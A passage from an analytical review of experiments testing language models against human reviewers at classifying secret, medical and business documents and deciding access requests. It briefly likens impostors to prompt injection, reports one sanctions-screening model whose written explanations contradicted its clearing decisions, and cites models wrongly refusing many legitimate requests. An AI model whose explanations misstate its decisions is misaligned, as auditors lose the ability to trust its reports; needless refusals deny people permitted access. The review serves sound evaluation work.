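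People can also badly overestimate how well they have done. In a 1985 study by David Blair and M. E. Maron, paralegals searched a collection of legal documents until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones, but they had found only 20%. The last section described models that report complete confidence and are often wrong, and staff may be no better at knowing when to ask for help.

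Relevance to a lawsuit is vaguer than most classification rules. Reviewers would surely agree more often about whether a file contains payment-card numbers. But judging whether a paraphrase reveals a secret, or whether a remark about an employee is health information, seems closer to the lawyers' task. For those judgments, 70% agreement between competent people would not be surprising.

### How people manage access

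There is less evidence on human access decisions. The federal audits mostly measure whether anyone carried out a required check, not whether that person reached the right answer.

Agencies must withdraw access to classified systems from staff who have not completed their security training. In its 2024 inspections, the oversight office found that only one agency out of five did this proactively. At another agency, several officials could still classify information although they had not made a classification decision in more than ten years. Such over-permissioning persists because no one has a pressing reason to end it.

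People may not carry out a security check even when directly ordered to. In April 2015 the Pentagon's intelligence chief told the department's components to check whether each official with original classification authority still needed it. The DoD Inspector General's *Follow up to DoD Evaluation of Over-Classification of National Security Information* (2016) reports that, of 106 security managers asked, 87 said their organisations had not done so and 15 said they had.

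Companies have a similar exercise, the periodic access review, in which a manager receives a list of her staff's permissions and confirms or revokes each one. She has an incentive to confirm them all, because a colleague who loses a necessary permission will soon complain that he can't work, while leaving an unnecessary one in place will probably have no effect that day. A completed review therefore doesn't show that anybody considered the entries. Ordinary software can find expired training and unused accounts, so a manager or a language model is needed only to judge whether somebody's current work justifies the access.

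Help-desk staff decide who gets access when callers ask for a password reset. In a lawsuit filed in 2025, Clorox alleges that staff at Cognizant, the contractor that ran its help desk, gave credentials to an impostor without checking who he was, and that this led to a damaging cyberattack in 2023. Cognizant disputes that it was responsible and says Clorox hired it for a narrow help-desk service, not to manage its security. Even if Clorox proves its claims, one case cannot show how often help desks are fooled, because that would also require a count of the impostors they turned away.

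The alleged failure was in authentication, which a model that decides access would not necessarily take over. But people can also be talked out of following a rule. An impostor who persuades a human agent to skip a check is doing roughly what prompt injection does to a model. A policy gate that won't reset a password until the caller has passed the check may be the remedy for both.

### People checking a machine

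Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without enough thought. If it is common among security staff, having a person review a model's output will prevent fewer errors than expected.

The Pentagon's marking tools, which are much simpler than language models, offer some evidence of how reliably people check a machine. Every email that the inspector general's staff reviewed for the 2013 evaluation had an error in its marking or classification. The staff partly blamed tools with a default marking, which a sender could accept without considering the email's content. In another case, a template automatically marked a document SECRET although its only content was a statement that there was "nothing significant to report".

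The problem has lasted. In the 2023 audit, several organisations said their databases and templates still filled in "For Official Use Only", a marking the department had replaced. In the 2026 advisory, the inspector general looked at 12 types of document that carried the required block. All 12 restricted distribution, and eight used markings whose official definition excludes Congress. The inspector general suspected that people were using restrictive markings by default, partly because of conflicting guidance.

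None of this comes from a controlled experiment comparing staff whose tool had a default with staff whose tool didn't, so we can't tell how many errors the defaults caused. Removing a tool can also do harm. The commander of one Air Force wing blamed inconsistent emails on the loss of a marking tool, but also said that staff sometimes could not correct the old markings in standard templates. In 2013 the department was preparing instructions to put marking tools on all its classified systems, remove the default and make the sender choose.

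Reviewers would probably defer to a language model more than to an email template, because the model is right more often, its suggestions vary with the content, and it can give a plausible reason for each one. A reviewer who has seen several hundred good suggestions in a row is somewhat justified in trusting the next.

The archive of 10,000 documents from the last section shows how much this matters. The model cleared 9,722 documents, of which 20 were sensitive. Let *a* be the share of cleared documents that a reviewer really examines, and *c* the chance that she recognises a sensitive one when she does. The number that still leak is then

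20 × (1 − *a* × *c*)

If the reviewer examines every document and recognises 80% of the sensitive ones, 4 sensitive documents will leak. If she examines only a tenth and approves the rest unread, about 18 will leak. Either way, the agency has a human signature on every document. A reviewer who approves everything will be right 99.8% of the time, so she may never learn she is doing the job badly.

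*c* is also easy to overestimate, because it is her accuracy on documents the model has already misclassified, not on ordinary ones. Some of these will be obvious to a person, such as one that uses a programme's nickname that everyone in the office knows, but others will be hard for anybody. If she would recognise only 30% of the misclassified documents, 14 of the 20 will leak even if she reads every page.

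Time sheets can expose some reviewers who approve documents without reading them. Roitblat and colleagues report that assessors in the 2008 TREC trial averaged 21.5 documents an hour. At that speed, one person would need about 11 weeks of full-time work to read 9,722 documents, so a reviewer whose log shows that she approved them all in three days didn't read them.

Human review adds more when the reviewer classifies a document before seeing the model's classification. In the Verizon study, two teams judged every document separately, and Oot read only the 30% on which they disagreed. An agency could replace one team with a model and send the disagreements to a senior officer. A person would still have to read every document once, and the agency would miss errors that the person and the model both made. Having people independently review only a random sample would cost less. They would miss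 most individual leaks, but the agency could estimate how many there are.

Review can also help when somebody has a specific objection and the reviewer has the power to act on it. In the same TREC trial, participants could appeal an assessor's decision to a senior authority on the topic. They appealed 966 of 13,339 decisions, and the authority reversed about 80% of those. The participants chose decisions that looked wrong, so 80% is not the assessors' error rate, but it does show that the authority didn't simply approve their decisions. An employee who is refused access can appeal in the same way. Wrongful disclosure seldom leads to an appeal, because the person who received the document has no reason to complain.

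A reviewer who sees the model's answer first, has no information the model lacked and must clear hundreds of cases a day won't prevent many mistakes. The reviewer's signature may still have a legal use, since original classification requires a named official who can answer for the decision.

### What "matching human reliability" can mean

A vendor who says that a model is as reliable as a person could have at least four comparisons in mind.

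**An average reviewer** is roughly the standard that Roitblat and colleagues set. They proposed that a machine is a reasonable substitute if it agrees with the original review at least as often as a second team of people does. The program that marks nothing responsive would easily pass on raw agreement, with its 90%, but its kappa would be zero. The two real systems did at least as well as the human teams on kappa as well. The standard is still low, because the human reviewers had trouble agreeing with one another. It suits routine labelling, where an average employee would otherwise do the work and a mistake is easy to correct.

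Matching the best expert in the office is harder, but experts disagree too. The Knight First Amendment Institute notes that the State Department may approve a document for release and the CIA may then insist that it stay secret. Even after Oot's rulings, the re-review and Verizon's original review overlapped by just 18%. An expert's answer is most useful as a standard when she also has the authority to make the rule, as a medical director does for access to psychiatric notes.

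When several people judge a case independently and then vote, the vote corrects many individual mistakes but not the errors they share. Few offices would pay three people to label a memo, so a panel is more useful for writing a test's answer key than for representing current practice. A model that matched a good panel would be more accurate than most of the staff it replaced.

A document may pass through a writer, a supervisor and an inspector, and its readers can challenge the label, so the number of leaks depends on all of them. A language model has to be compared with this whole process as it actually runs, which may be much weaker than the process in the manual. *Managing Sensitive Information*, a report by the US Congress's audit office (GAO), found that only 8 of 19 Defense Department components carried out self-inspections.

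For an agency that releases documents, the fairest comparison is between the model and the whole review process, because a model can match the average employee and still make the process worse. Suppose a clerk misses 10% of the sensitive documents and a second reader catches a third of those, so 6.7% get out. If the agency replaces both people with a model that misses 10%, as the clerk did, it will leak 50% more sensitive documents than before.

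## Experiments on classifying documents

Researchers have tested models on diplomatic cables, hospital notes, invented business files and sanctions lists. Only a few of these tests also measured human performance. The others scored models against the documents' existing labels, so their scores are only as accurate as those labels.

### Government secrets

The test closest to the Pentagon's plans is *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (Gelbard and Hamilton, 2025), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a military research centre. Gelbard and Hamilton trained several programs to predict the original markings of declassified US documents from *DISC* (Bass, Albanese and Zampieri), a public dataset. The most successful was DeBERTa, a small language model that sorts texts but can't hold a conversation. It correctly labelled just over 70% of the TOP SECRET documents, and its macro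 F1 score, which averages performance across the markings, was 0.75.

DeBERTa gave just over 70% of the TOP SECRET documents their correct marking. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each marking, which combine precision and recall. TOP SECRET documents were scarce in the collection, but they count as much in this average as documents with the most common marking. The average can still hide a low score on one marking, since scores of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.60 would also give 0.75. Simpler statistical programs had about the same overall accuracy as DeBERTa but were worse at finding TOP SECRET documents.

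If an office used this model to mark 1,000 TOP SECRET documents, nearly 300 could be marked too low. A document wrongly marked SECRET would still be on a classified network, though more people could open it, while one wrongly marked UNCLASSIFIED might be sent by ordinary email. Recall does not distinguish between these errors. The study's summary gives no figure for how often the model marked lower-level documents TOP SECRET.

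Sariçiçek and Dener (2026), in *SACHN-DeBERTa-v3-Large*, did report which wrong labels their model gave. They trained an extended version of DeBERTa on diplomatic cables from WikiLeaks. Of the 66 SECRET cables in the test, the model marked 51 SECRET, 15 CONFIDENTIAL and none UNCLASSIFIED. Its F1 score implies that it wrongly marked three other cables SECRET. If the Lincoln Laboratory model made the same kind of mistake, it would have marked most of the documents it missed one level too low, which is bad but not the worst case.

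I would not lean on Sariçiçek and Dener's headline scores, which were 96% accuracy on the cables and 92% on 24,706 older diplomatic papers.

The three training runs behind those scores differed only in their random starting point. On the older papers, one run was 71% accurate and another 94%, although all three had macro F1 scores of roughly 67% to 70% on a separate set of validation documents. Sariçiçek and Dener attribute the 71% result to an unlucky start, but only that run's test result is in line with its validation result. When a model does far better on the test than on validation, its training data may have included some of the test documents. If that happened here, 71% is the more realistic figure.

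Sariçiçek and Dener also fine-tuned three conversational language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The best accuracy on the cables was 64%, compared with 59% for a program that marked every cable UNCLASSIFIED. They conclude that such models are structurally unsuited to the job. This goes further than their evidence, because the models were small, were compressed to save memory, and read at most the first 500 words of each document. Sariçiçek and Dener did not try a large commercial model.

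Leftover markings can make any of these scores too high. *Benchmarking Classical and Transformer-Based Models for Document Sensitivity Classification* (Zainab, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) sorted WikiLeaks cables into sensitive and non-sensitive, using the labels officials had given them. A simple program that weighs the words in a text was 99% accurate on the raw cables, but many of these still had codes such as "(S)" in front of secret paragraphs, which revealed the label. On a cleaned set of 16,000 cables, the same program was 86% accurate.

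BERT, an older relative of DeBERTa, performed best on the cleaned set. It found 86.7% of the sensitive cables with a precision of 92.2%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 8% of the harmless ones. Precision was this high partly because just over half the cables in the test were sensitive. In the archive of 10,000 documents with 200 sensitive ones, a model with the same error rates would release 27 sensitive documents and withhold about 790 harmless ones, and its precision would fall to 18%.

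BERT probably missed some sensitive cables because it read only the first 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each one. The median sensitive cable had 276 words, while the median harmless one had 64. Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*, built a system that also reads the end of each cable. That raised recall to 92.0%, but the system wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless cables. Recall reached 93.5% when they added another component, which reads the whole document, and a small language model to settle disagreements.

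These models all learned from examples what officials tended to mark, without working from a classification guide. The Air Force forbids its human classifiers to rely on that sort of general impression. Gelbard and Hamilton suggest that future systems look up the authoritative guidance as they work.

### Business and personal files

*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) tested a conversational model on a wider range of material. The model is part of TorchSight, Dobrovolskyi's own free program for finding sensitive files without sending them to an outside company. It is a version of Qwen 3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 78,358 examples. GPT-4 wrote more than half of the examples.

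The main test had 1,000 synthetic documents in seven categories: credentials (such as passwords), personal data, financial, medical, confidential, malicious and safe. A second test used 500 documents from public collections. The commercial models, all from 2025, received the same instructions as TorchSight.

| Model | Correct category, 1,000 synthetic documents | Safe documents wrongly flagged | Correct subcategory | Correct category, 500 held-out documents |
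|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchSight | 95.0% | 2.0% | 48.2% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9% | 33.2% | 23.0% | 86.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79.9% | 22.4% | 22.5% | not reported |
| GPT-5 | 76.9% | 48.8% | 11.6% | 65.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4% | 63.2% | 21.0% | 82.0% |

TorchSight's precision and recall on safe documents imply that it passed about 7 of the other 750 as safe, a miss rate of about 1%, and wrongly flagged few of the safe ones.

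The comparison with the commercial models is much less informative. TorchSight was trained with the instructions used in the test, while the other models had not seen them before. Nobody adapted the wording to each model or added worked examples. Nearly two thirds of Gemini's mistakes were safe documents it flagged, and the test deliberately included harmless documents that looked dangerous. An office whose model flagged the sample passwords in a software tutorial would add a sentence to the instructions, and the test doesn't show how much of the gap that would close. The Qwen model scored 86.3% before any fine-tuning, ahead of all four commercial models, which also suggests that the test partly measured how well each model suited the prompt.

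All the models did much worse on the 51 subcategories than on the seven broad categories. GPT-5 often made up its own subcategory names, such as a separate one for Amazon access keys. A person would understand that label, but a policy gate would have no rule for it. Software can force a model to choose from a fixed list, which would prevent made-up names, but the model could still choose the wrong subcategory.

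TorchSight mislabelled 32 of the 100 medical documents, 22 as personal data and 10 as confidential. It recognised all 32 as sensitive, but a policy gate would still apply the wrong access rule to them.

The 500 held-out documents are a better guide to real use, but they include no credentials, financial records or confidential papers. All but 100 came from collections that had also supplied training examples. Those 100 were medical transcriptions, from a collection that Dobrovolskyi kept out of the training data. TorchSight put 82 of them in the right category, while the original Qwen and the three commercial models tested got all 100 right. Fine-tuning seems to have improved results on the kinds of document used in training but made them worse on the medical transcriptions.

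### Removing identities from medical records

Hospitals remove names, dates and record numbers from patients' notes before sharing them for research. *Benchmarking transformer-based models for medical record de-identification* (Kuo, Soltan and colleagues, 2025) compared several programs with clinicians at this task on 3,650 records from a British hospital group. The paper calculates recall and precision over identifying words, not whole documents.

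| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 98.6% | 96.7% |
| Microsoft's de-identification service | 95.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4, given ten worked examples | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, given five worked examples | 99.0% | 7.7% |

Out of every 1,000 identifying words, the clinicians missed 14, Microsoft's service missed 50 and GPT-4 missed 76. Llama, a small open model, missed only 10, so a vendor could make it look better than the clinicians by quoting only its recall. But it also deleted about 12 harmless words for each identifying one.

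The clinicians' figures come from comparing the clinicians with one another. Every difference arose because one of them had overlooked a word, and they agreed about the word once someone pointed it out. This task has clear answers, and people fail at it mainly through inattention, whereas in the lawyers' review people disagreed about what counted.

GPT-4 also performed unevenly, with an F1 of 0.95 on laboratory reports that follow a template and 0.67 on free-form reports of bone and joint X-rays. A hospital that tested it only on the laboratory reports would greatly overestimate how well it handles the X-ray reports. This version of GPT-4 dates from early 2024, so a current model may well do better.

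Scores also look worse when counted per document rather than per identifier. Dorémus, Russon and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Moderate-Sized Language Models for Reliable Patient Data Deidentification*, fine-tuned three open models on notes from an emergency department in Bordeaux. The best, Mistral 7B, had an F1 of 97% on individual identifiers, and it changed very little of the remaining text. But it left at least one identifier in 63 of the 935 notes that contained any. Most of the missed identifiers were places or dates. Four of the 3,000 test notes still contained a name, and only one of those names was a patient's.

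### Legal review

Before lawyers hand documents to an opponent, they remove those covered by privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. Disclosing a privileged document can reveal the client's strategy. There is little public evidence on how well language models identify privileged documents, and a widely reported comparison with human reviewers tested judgments of relevance, not privilege.

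Keeling and colleagues compared a generative AI tool called aiR with a team of reviewers using older machine-learning software. The tool found 87.7% of the relevant documents, and 28.6% of the documents it selected were relevant. The team found 64.4% of the relevant documents, and 39.2% of its selections were relevant. The team scored slightly higher on F1, which combines these two measures, at 49% to 43%.

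*Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (2026) argues that these figures are not comparable. In the older process, people discarded some of the documents that the software had selected, but nobody did that for aiR. When the analysis treated both systems the same way, the difference almost vanished. One expert's view of relevance was also the answer key, so a score partly reflects how closely a reviewer, or the person who wrote the tool's instructions, agreed with that expert. Privilege is probably harder to judge from the text than relevance, because it can depend on whether someone in an email was acting as a lawyer and who else saw it.

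In *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025), people did much worse than models at judging whether lines on lawyers' invoices complied with billing rules. The top models reached an F-score of 81%, and the best group of human reviewers 43%. An F-score doesn't show whether the errors were mostly missed violations or compliant lines wrongly flagged. The researchers also work for Onit, a company with a commercial interest in such software. Invoices have little to do with secrecy, but applying written rules to many short entries resembles routine labelling more than searching for relevant documents does.

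### Sanctions lists

Banks must check their customers and payments against official lists of sanctioned people and organisations. The usual software uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two spellings are, and most of its alerts are false. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff study, Allen and Hatfield (2025) asked language models to compare 2,756 pairs of names or addresses. For example, a model had to match "Mellat Ins. Co.", but not "Mellot Insurance Corp.", to Mellat Insurance Company.

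The four larger models raised 92% fewer false alarms than the best fuzzy matching method and found 11% more true matches, averaged over several thresholds. These are relative improvements, not error rates, and the study did not compare the models with people. The test was also easier than a bank's work in some respects. Half the pairs were true matches, GPT-4o wrote the difficult variants, and the organisations came from ten Western countries. Allen and Hatfield did not test the names of individuals, and they acknowledge that names transliterated from Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi are harder to standardise.

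The larger models took about three minutes to compare 400 pairs, while fuzzy matching took 0.007 seconds. When Allen and Hatfield used simple software for the obvious cases and sent only the uncertain ones to a model, the time fell by 45% with no loss of accuracy. This is a form of referral in which the uncertain cases go to a language model instead of a human expert.

*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (Huyut, 2026) tested models on work closer to that of a junior bank analyst, who reads an alert and either clears it or refers it to an investigator. Huyut invented 12,200 customers, some based on people on the British and EU sanctions lists, and gave three open models the alerts and a 291-word policy. The models could clear an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was not the listed person. For comparison, an ordinary rule cleared any alert with a conflicting date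 of birth.

| | Listed people wrongly cleared | Innocent customers with alerts wrongly referred |
|---|---|---|
| Date-of-birth rule | 1.8% | 18.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 1.9% | 12.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash Next | 2.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 0.4% |

The models did better with innocent customers because they could tell that two similar surnames were different names. They missed matches for different reasons. One model treated small discrepancies in a date as proof of a different person, although the policy prohibited this. Another mistook reordered or mistyped names for different ones. The third cleared some alerts but wrote in its explanations that they should be referred, so an auditor who read only the explanations would have thought those decisions were correct.

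The largest losses came earlier, in the fuzzy matching, which raised no alert for 31% of the listed people whose Arabic names Huyut had spelled in the Turkish way, so no model or analyst could have caught them.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Huyut decided in advance to call a model safe enough if the test could show that its miss rate was less than two percentage points above the rule's. All three models passed. But the rule should not have missed anybody. The program that generated the customers mistakenly gave 21 listed people conflicting dates of birth. The rule cleared them, as the policy required, and the test counted this as an error.

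Without those 21 customers, the rule missed nobody, while the models missed 1.6% to 2.2% and all failed. Errors affecting fewer than 2% of the 1,200 listed customers were enough to reverse the conclusion about safety. Huyut now recommends using such models only after an automatic date check and referring every doubtful name to a person.

TorchSight's labels had a similar problem. Two reviewers relabelled 200 of the test documents without seeing the original labels or the model's answers. The model had disagreed with the original label on 25 of them, and the reviewers found the label wrong in 15 of those cases. So at least 7.5% of the sample was mislabelled, which is more than the model's 5% error rate in the main test. When labels are that unreliable, a test can't show whether a model that scores 95% is better than one that scores 93%.

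Dobrovolskyi reports 90.8% accuracy on the 195 documents left after removing ambiguous ones, which implies about 18 errors. Only 10 of these remained from the disagreements, so the correction did not simply raise the model's score. The other eight or so may be documents that the model and the original label got wrong in the same way, which an audit of disagreements alone would miss.

Real documents have labels chosen by officials, but the 2006 audit of withdrawn records found that only 64% of them clearly deserved classification. A model trained on such decisions may learn to over-classify, and a test based on the same kind of decisions will count those errors as correct. Researchers also have to decide how to treat old markings such as "Limited Official Use". Zainab and colleagues counted it as sensitive. Sariçiçek and Dener left it out of their main test on the cables, and when they counted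 it as unclassified in a side experiment, accuracy rose from 95.2% to 97.3%.

### Secrets that researchers cannot publish

Researchers can't lawfully build a public test from an agency's current secrets, so they use leaked cables, declassified papers or invented documents. Each differs from the files that a Pentagon system would handle. The WikiLeaks cables have no regular TOP SECRET class. Declassified papers exclude whatever officials still consider too dangerous to release after decades. Leaked and declassified documents are also on the internet, so a commercial model may have been trained on them, including their markings. A high score on them might not carry over to new documents.

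Invented documents can contain clues that real ones lack. TorchSight put all 100 of its invented confidential documents in the right category, while the Lincoln Laboratory model missed nearly three in ten real TOP SECRET ones. The Lincoln Laboratory model had the harder task, because it had to choose between levels of secrecy. But Dobrovolskyi also lists TOP SECRET markings as typical content of the confidential category, so TorchSight may have recognised some documents by the kind of marking that Zainab and colleagues removed. Invented text isn't always easier to classify. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini both scored over six points higher on the 500 public documents than on the synthetic ones, which included deliberate traps.

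Private companies' data is scarce for similar reasons. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) notes that sanctions data is usually proprietary or restricted, and Bass and colleagues describe the same obstacle to research on classified information. An agency can test a model on its own files, using its own classification guide, but outsiders could not then check the labels.

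## Experiments on deciding who gets access

Three experiments have tested whether language models can decide who may see or use something. One took its answer key from a policy written for an invented clinic, another from the choices of 307 phone users, and the third from the output of another language model. All three assume that requesters are honest, so they measure ordinary mistakes, not whether models can resist deception.

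### Labelling an invented clinic's documents

Thornton and colleagues tested in five steps what happens to a clinic's access policy when a model takes over the labelling and nothing else changes.

1. They wrote the correct label for each of 105 documents by hand, including its access-control list. Then they had Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 write a prescription, salary letter or other document to fit each label.
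2. They had each of the 24 invented people request every document, which makes 2,520 requests. With the handwritten labels, the policy gate permitted 259 and refused 2,261, exactly as the policy required.
3. They had a language model label the documents afresh. It saw the text, title, document type and name of the person concerned, along with definitions of the seven sensitivity labels and six roles. Its instructions also contained part of the policy, for example that financial records go to billing staff and mental-health records only to doctors.
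4. They ran the same gate on the same 2,520 requests with the model's labels, so any changed decision had to come from a changed label.
5. They repeated the labelling five times with identical input for each of seven configurations, which were six models, one of them tested both with and without extended reasoning.

| Configuration | Sensitivity label matched | Access-control list matched | Wrongful disclosures | Wrongful refusals | Decisions that changed across five runs |
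|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 78% | 55% | 40 | 31 | 115 |
| Opus 4.8, no extended reasoning | 83% | 57% | 44 | 27 | 108 |
| Sonnet 5 | 82% | 52% | 64 | 34 | 96 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 84% | 30% | 39 | 28 | 124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 23% | 9 | 100 | 40 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83% | 80% | 11 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 82% | 69% | 16 | 36 | 13 |

Every column except the last shows results from each configuration's first run. The models released between 0.4% and 2.8% of what the policy required them to withhold, and refused between 10% and 39% of legitimate requests. GPT-5.4-mini made the fewest mistakes, 37 in 2,520 (98.5% accuracy), but still refused one in ten legitimate requests.

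The sensitivity labels were fairly easy to assign, because 19 of the 21 document types always had the same one. Most mistakes were mix-ups between ordinary clinical and financial records, some of which contained both kinds of detail. These mix-ups did little harm, because the gate requires an authorised relationship with the patient for either label. When Thornton and colleagues restored the handwritten fields one at a time, the access-control list was the field that reversed each wrongful disclosure.

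A list counted as wrong if it had even one role too many or too few, so a wrong list doesn't always cause a leak. If a model wrongly adds "Billing Specialist" to a patient's chart, the chart is exposed only if a billing specialist also has an authorised relationship with that patient. This requirement is partly why GPT-5.4 caused only nine wrongful disclosures despite getting 77% of the lists wrong. A clinic with looser relationship records would have less protection.

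GPT-5.4 also did far worse on the lists than its own smaller versions, although it was the best at sensitivity labels. A more capable model may be no better at guessing a decision that the document doesn't contain. GPT-5.4 may also have consistently misread one instruction, which an administrator could fix by adding a sentence. Thornton and colleagues did not test models that had the clinic's complete rules, so their result applies to models that fill gaps in a policy and is weaker evidence about models that follow a full one.

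The experiment has no human baseline either. One annotator's labels served as the answer key, and a second clinic manager given the same instructions might also have disagreed with many of the lists. The model that wrote the synthetic documents had seen the correct labels, which may have made those labels easier to recover. The test of legitimate requests is also limited, because 24 of the 259 were for the same public pamphlet.

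### Different answers to the same request

The comparison between runs does not depend on the annotator. Between 13 and 124 of the 2,520 access decisions changed from run to run, even though the model's input was identical. Opus 4.8 caused 34 wrongful disclosures in its best run and 57 in its worst.

If a clinic had a model label every document once, its access policy would depend on which run it happened to keep. If the model instead labeled documents at each request, a nurse might be able to open a chart on Monday but not on Tuesday.

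Each configuration gave the same sensitivity label all five times for 87% to 99% of documents, but the same access-control list for only 26% to 91%. When repeated runs disagree about who may read a type of document, the written policy probably leaves that question open, and an administrator should settle it. Agreement between runs is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. GPT-5.4-nano gave the same list all five times for 91% of documents, but matched the clinic's list for only 69%.

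The number of decisions a model changes between runs is also a poor guide to the risk of wrongful disclosure. GPT-5.4 changed 40 decisions, but all of them involved people entitled to the document, and it wrongly released the same nine items in every run. GPT-5.4-nano changed only 13, but nine of those were requests that the policy forbade. A majority vote over five runs barely helped Opus 4.8. The combined labels caused 33 wrongful disclosures, one fewer than its best single run.

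Anthropic's models were less stable than OpenAI's, but the comparison isn't fair because Thornton and colleagues set the randomness of OpenAI's models to zero where they could and ran Anthropic's at their default settings. The OpenAI models still changed their answers, so turning the randomness down doesn't make a model as consistent as a policy gate.

### Disclosures that ended up in court

In a smaller test, Thornton and colleagues used judges' rulings as the correct answers. They gave the same seven configurations 214 disclosures of health information from real court cases and asked whether HIPAA permitted each disclosure, prohibited it or did not apply. The test had no gate, and each configuration answered once.

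GPT-5.4-mini was the most accurate, agreeing with the courts on 87.8% of the cases. But only 20 of the 214 disclosures were prohibited, and it permitted 11 of those. A program that never answered "prohibited" and got everything else right would have scored 90.7%.

With only twenty cases, the true share of prohibited disclosures that this model would permit could be anywhere from about a third to three quarters. Disputes that reach a court are also probably harder than a clinic's daily requests. Still, a compliance office mainly needs to catch prohibited disclosures, and on those the best model did about as well as random guessing.

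### Permissions on a phone

In *Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?*, Groschupp, Lain and colleagues (2025) studied decisions about whether to grant phone apps' requests for access to things such as the camera, contacts or location. The researchers, from ETH Zurich and Huawei, recruited 307 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant wrote a short statement of their privacy preferences and then decided on about 50 requests from well-known apps. The researchers compared the resulting 14,682 decisions with those of language models.

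Six models first decided without seeing anyone's preferences. They chose the same answer as most participants on 75% to 86% of the 111 different requests, with GPT-4.1 the highest. Every model granted the six requests that were essential to the user's task, such as using the camera to take a picture.

Another six requests were plainly unnecessary, because they brought the user no benefit or had nothing to do with what the app was doing. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 refused all of them, while Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3 refused only three. Some models accepted a plausible excuse, for example that a booking app needs the user's location because it is a location-based service. Participants refused these requests only 55% of the time.

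The models agreed with individual participants less often than with the majority. GPT-4o and Mistral Medium 3 matched about 67% of individual decisions. A model that gives everyone the same answer could not do very well here, because people disagree. More than 75% of participants agreed on only four of the 15 requests that depended on personal preference. On the other 11, even a model that always gave the majority's answer would contradict at least a quarter of participants.

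Groschupp and colleagues then gave the two models each participant's written statement. Average agreement rose only slightly, to about 70%, but the effect varied widely between participants. One participant's agreement with GPT-4o rose by 55 percentage points, and another's fell by 33. The statements helped most when people held firm views and acted on them. Some participants described themselves as permissive and then refused most requests, or the reverse, and a model that followed their statements agreed with them less often than a model without the statements. Also showing the model eight of a person's own decisions did not improve agreement.

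Following a stated preference can also make a phone less safe. One participant wrote, "I grant all permissions an app wants/needs." A model that follows this will approve unnecessary requests too, even those it would have refused based on its general knowledge. Something like this seems to have happened with Mistral. With the users' statements, it granted access that the user had refused in 8.8% of decisions on unnecessary requests, up from 4.4% without them. Across all requests, however, both models became more cautious on average, and GPT-4o's share of such grants fell from 16.4% to 10.4%. The danger is therefore limited to certain users and requests, but these include the requests where users most need protection.

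Users sometimes change their minds about access after seeing a model's reasons for a different choice. When GPT-4o and a participant disagreed about whether to grant access, the researchers showed the participant the model's choice and its reasons. In 49% of these 611 cases the participant then preferred the model's choice, in 42% she did not, and in the rest she was unsure. Participants accepted the model's choice about 60% of the time when it denied access they had allowed, but only 27% of the time when it allowed access they had denied.

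This is encouraging for a cautious assistant, but it doesn't show that the model was right half the time. Participants saw the model's argument but none for their own choice, so some may have changed their minds only because the argument was persuasive, as Groschupp and colleagues acknowledge. They estimate that the model chose correctly in 79% to 99% of cases, depending on the type of request, but in the lower figures they count every such change of mind as a success for the model.

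The researchers also tried having GPT-4o refer uncertain requests to the user. If it could grant access only when it was completely confident, and refuse when it was at least 50% confident, it would decide 64% of requests and leave the rest to the user. It never granted anything that the user had refused, but it achieved this largely by refusing requests, and 30% of its decisions refused something that the user had allowed. The researchers measured this on the same decisions they used to explore the cut-offs, so the result may not hold for new users. The method also needs a model whose confidence is related to how many people agree with its choices. GPT-4o was more confident when more participants agreed with its choice, but GPT-4.1's confidence had no detectable connection with their agreement.

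### Requests for company information

*Can a Large Language Model Keep My Secrets?* (Hemken, Koneru and colleagues, 2025) directly compared people and models on office requests. The researchers, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, started from real emails sent at Enron, the American energy company, and used GPT-4o-mini to generate new ones asking for confidential information, each with a rule and a correct answer. In one, a man in marketing asks for the fees in a particular deal. The rule allows only finance and accounting staff, certain executives and auditors to see those fees, so the correct answer is "denied".

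Twenty-three master's students judged 20 of these emails. Those who saw the relevant rule gave the expected answer 79% of the time, compared with 56% for those who saw only the email. On the same emails, GPT-4o-mini scored 90% with the rule and 85% without it. Hemken and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on more than 1,500 similar emails, and it scored 98% with the rule and 96% without it.

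These results don't show that the fine-tuned model is better than people at deciding access, because the expected answers came from GPT-4o-mini, not from anyone with authority over a company. The researchers checked the test emails for logical flaws, but they concede that many follow the same pattern and that some of the restrictions make little sense. The model was also trained on 1,500 emails from the same source, while the students had no such training, so it could have learned how that source words requests that should be denied. The marketing man, for instance, says in his email that he knows the information is restricted to other departments.

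The 96% score without the rule is the most suspicious. Hemken and colleagues say that these cases do not really have a correct answer, because the decision depends on a rule that the reader can't see. A model that scores 96% on them has probably learned to predict GPT-4o-mini. Among the students who weren't given the rule, an average of 72% chose the more popular answer to an email, but only 56% of their answers matched the key, so on several emails most students must have chosen the answer marked wrong in the key.

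The students are also a poor substitute for security staff. They were taking a course in information security management, and the researchers suggest they may not have known enough about how American companies are organised. The side-by-side comparison on the students' 20 emails leaves out the fine-tuned model.

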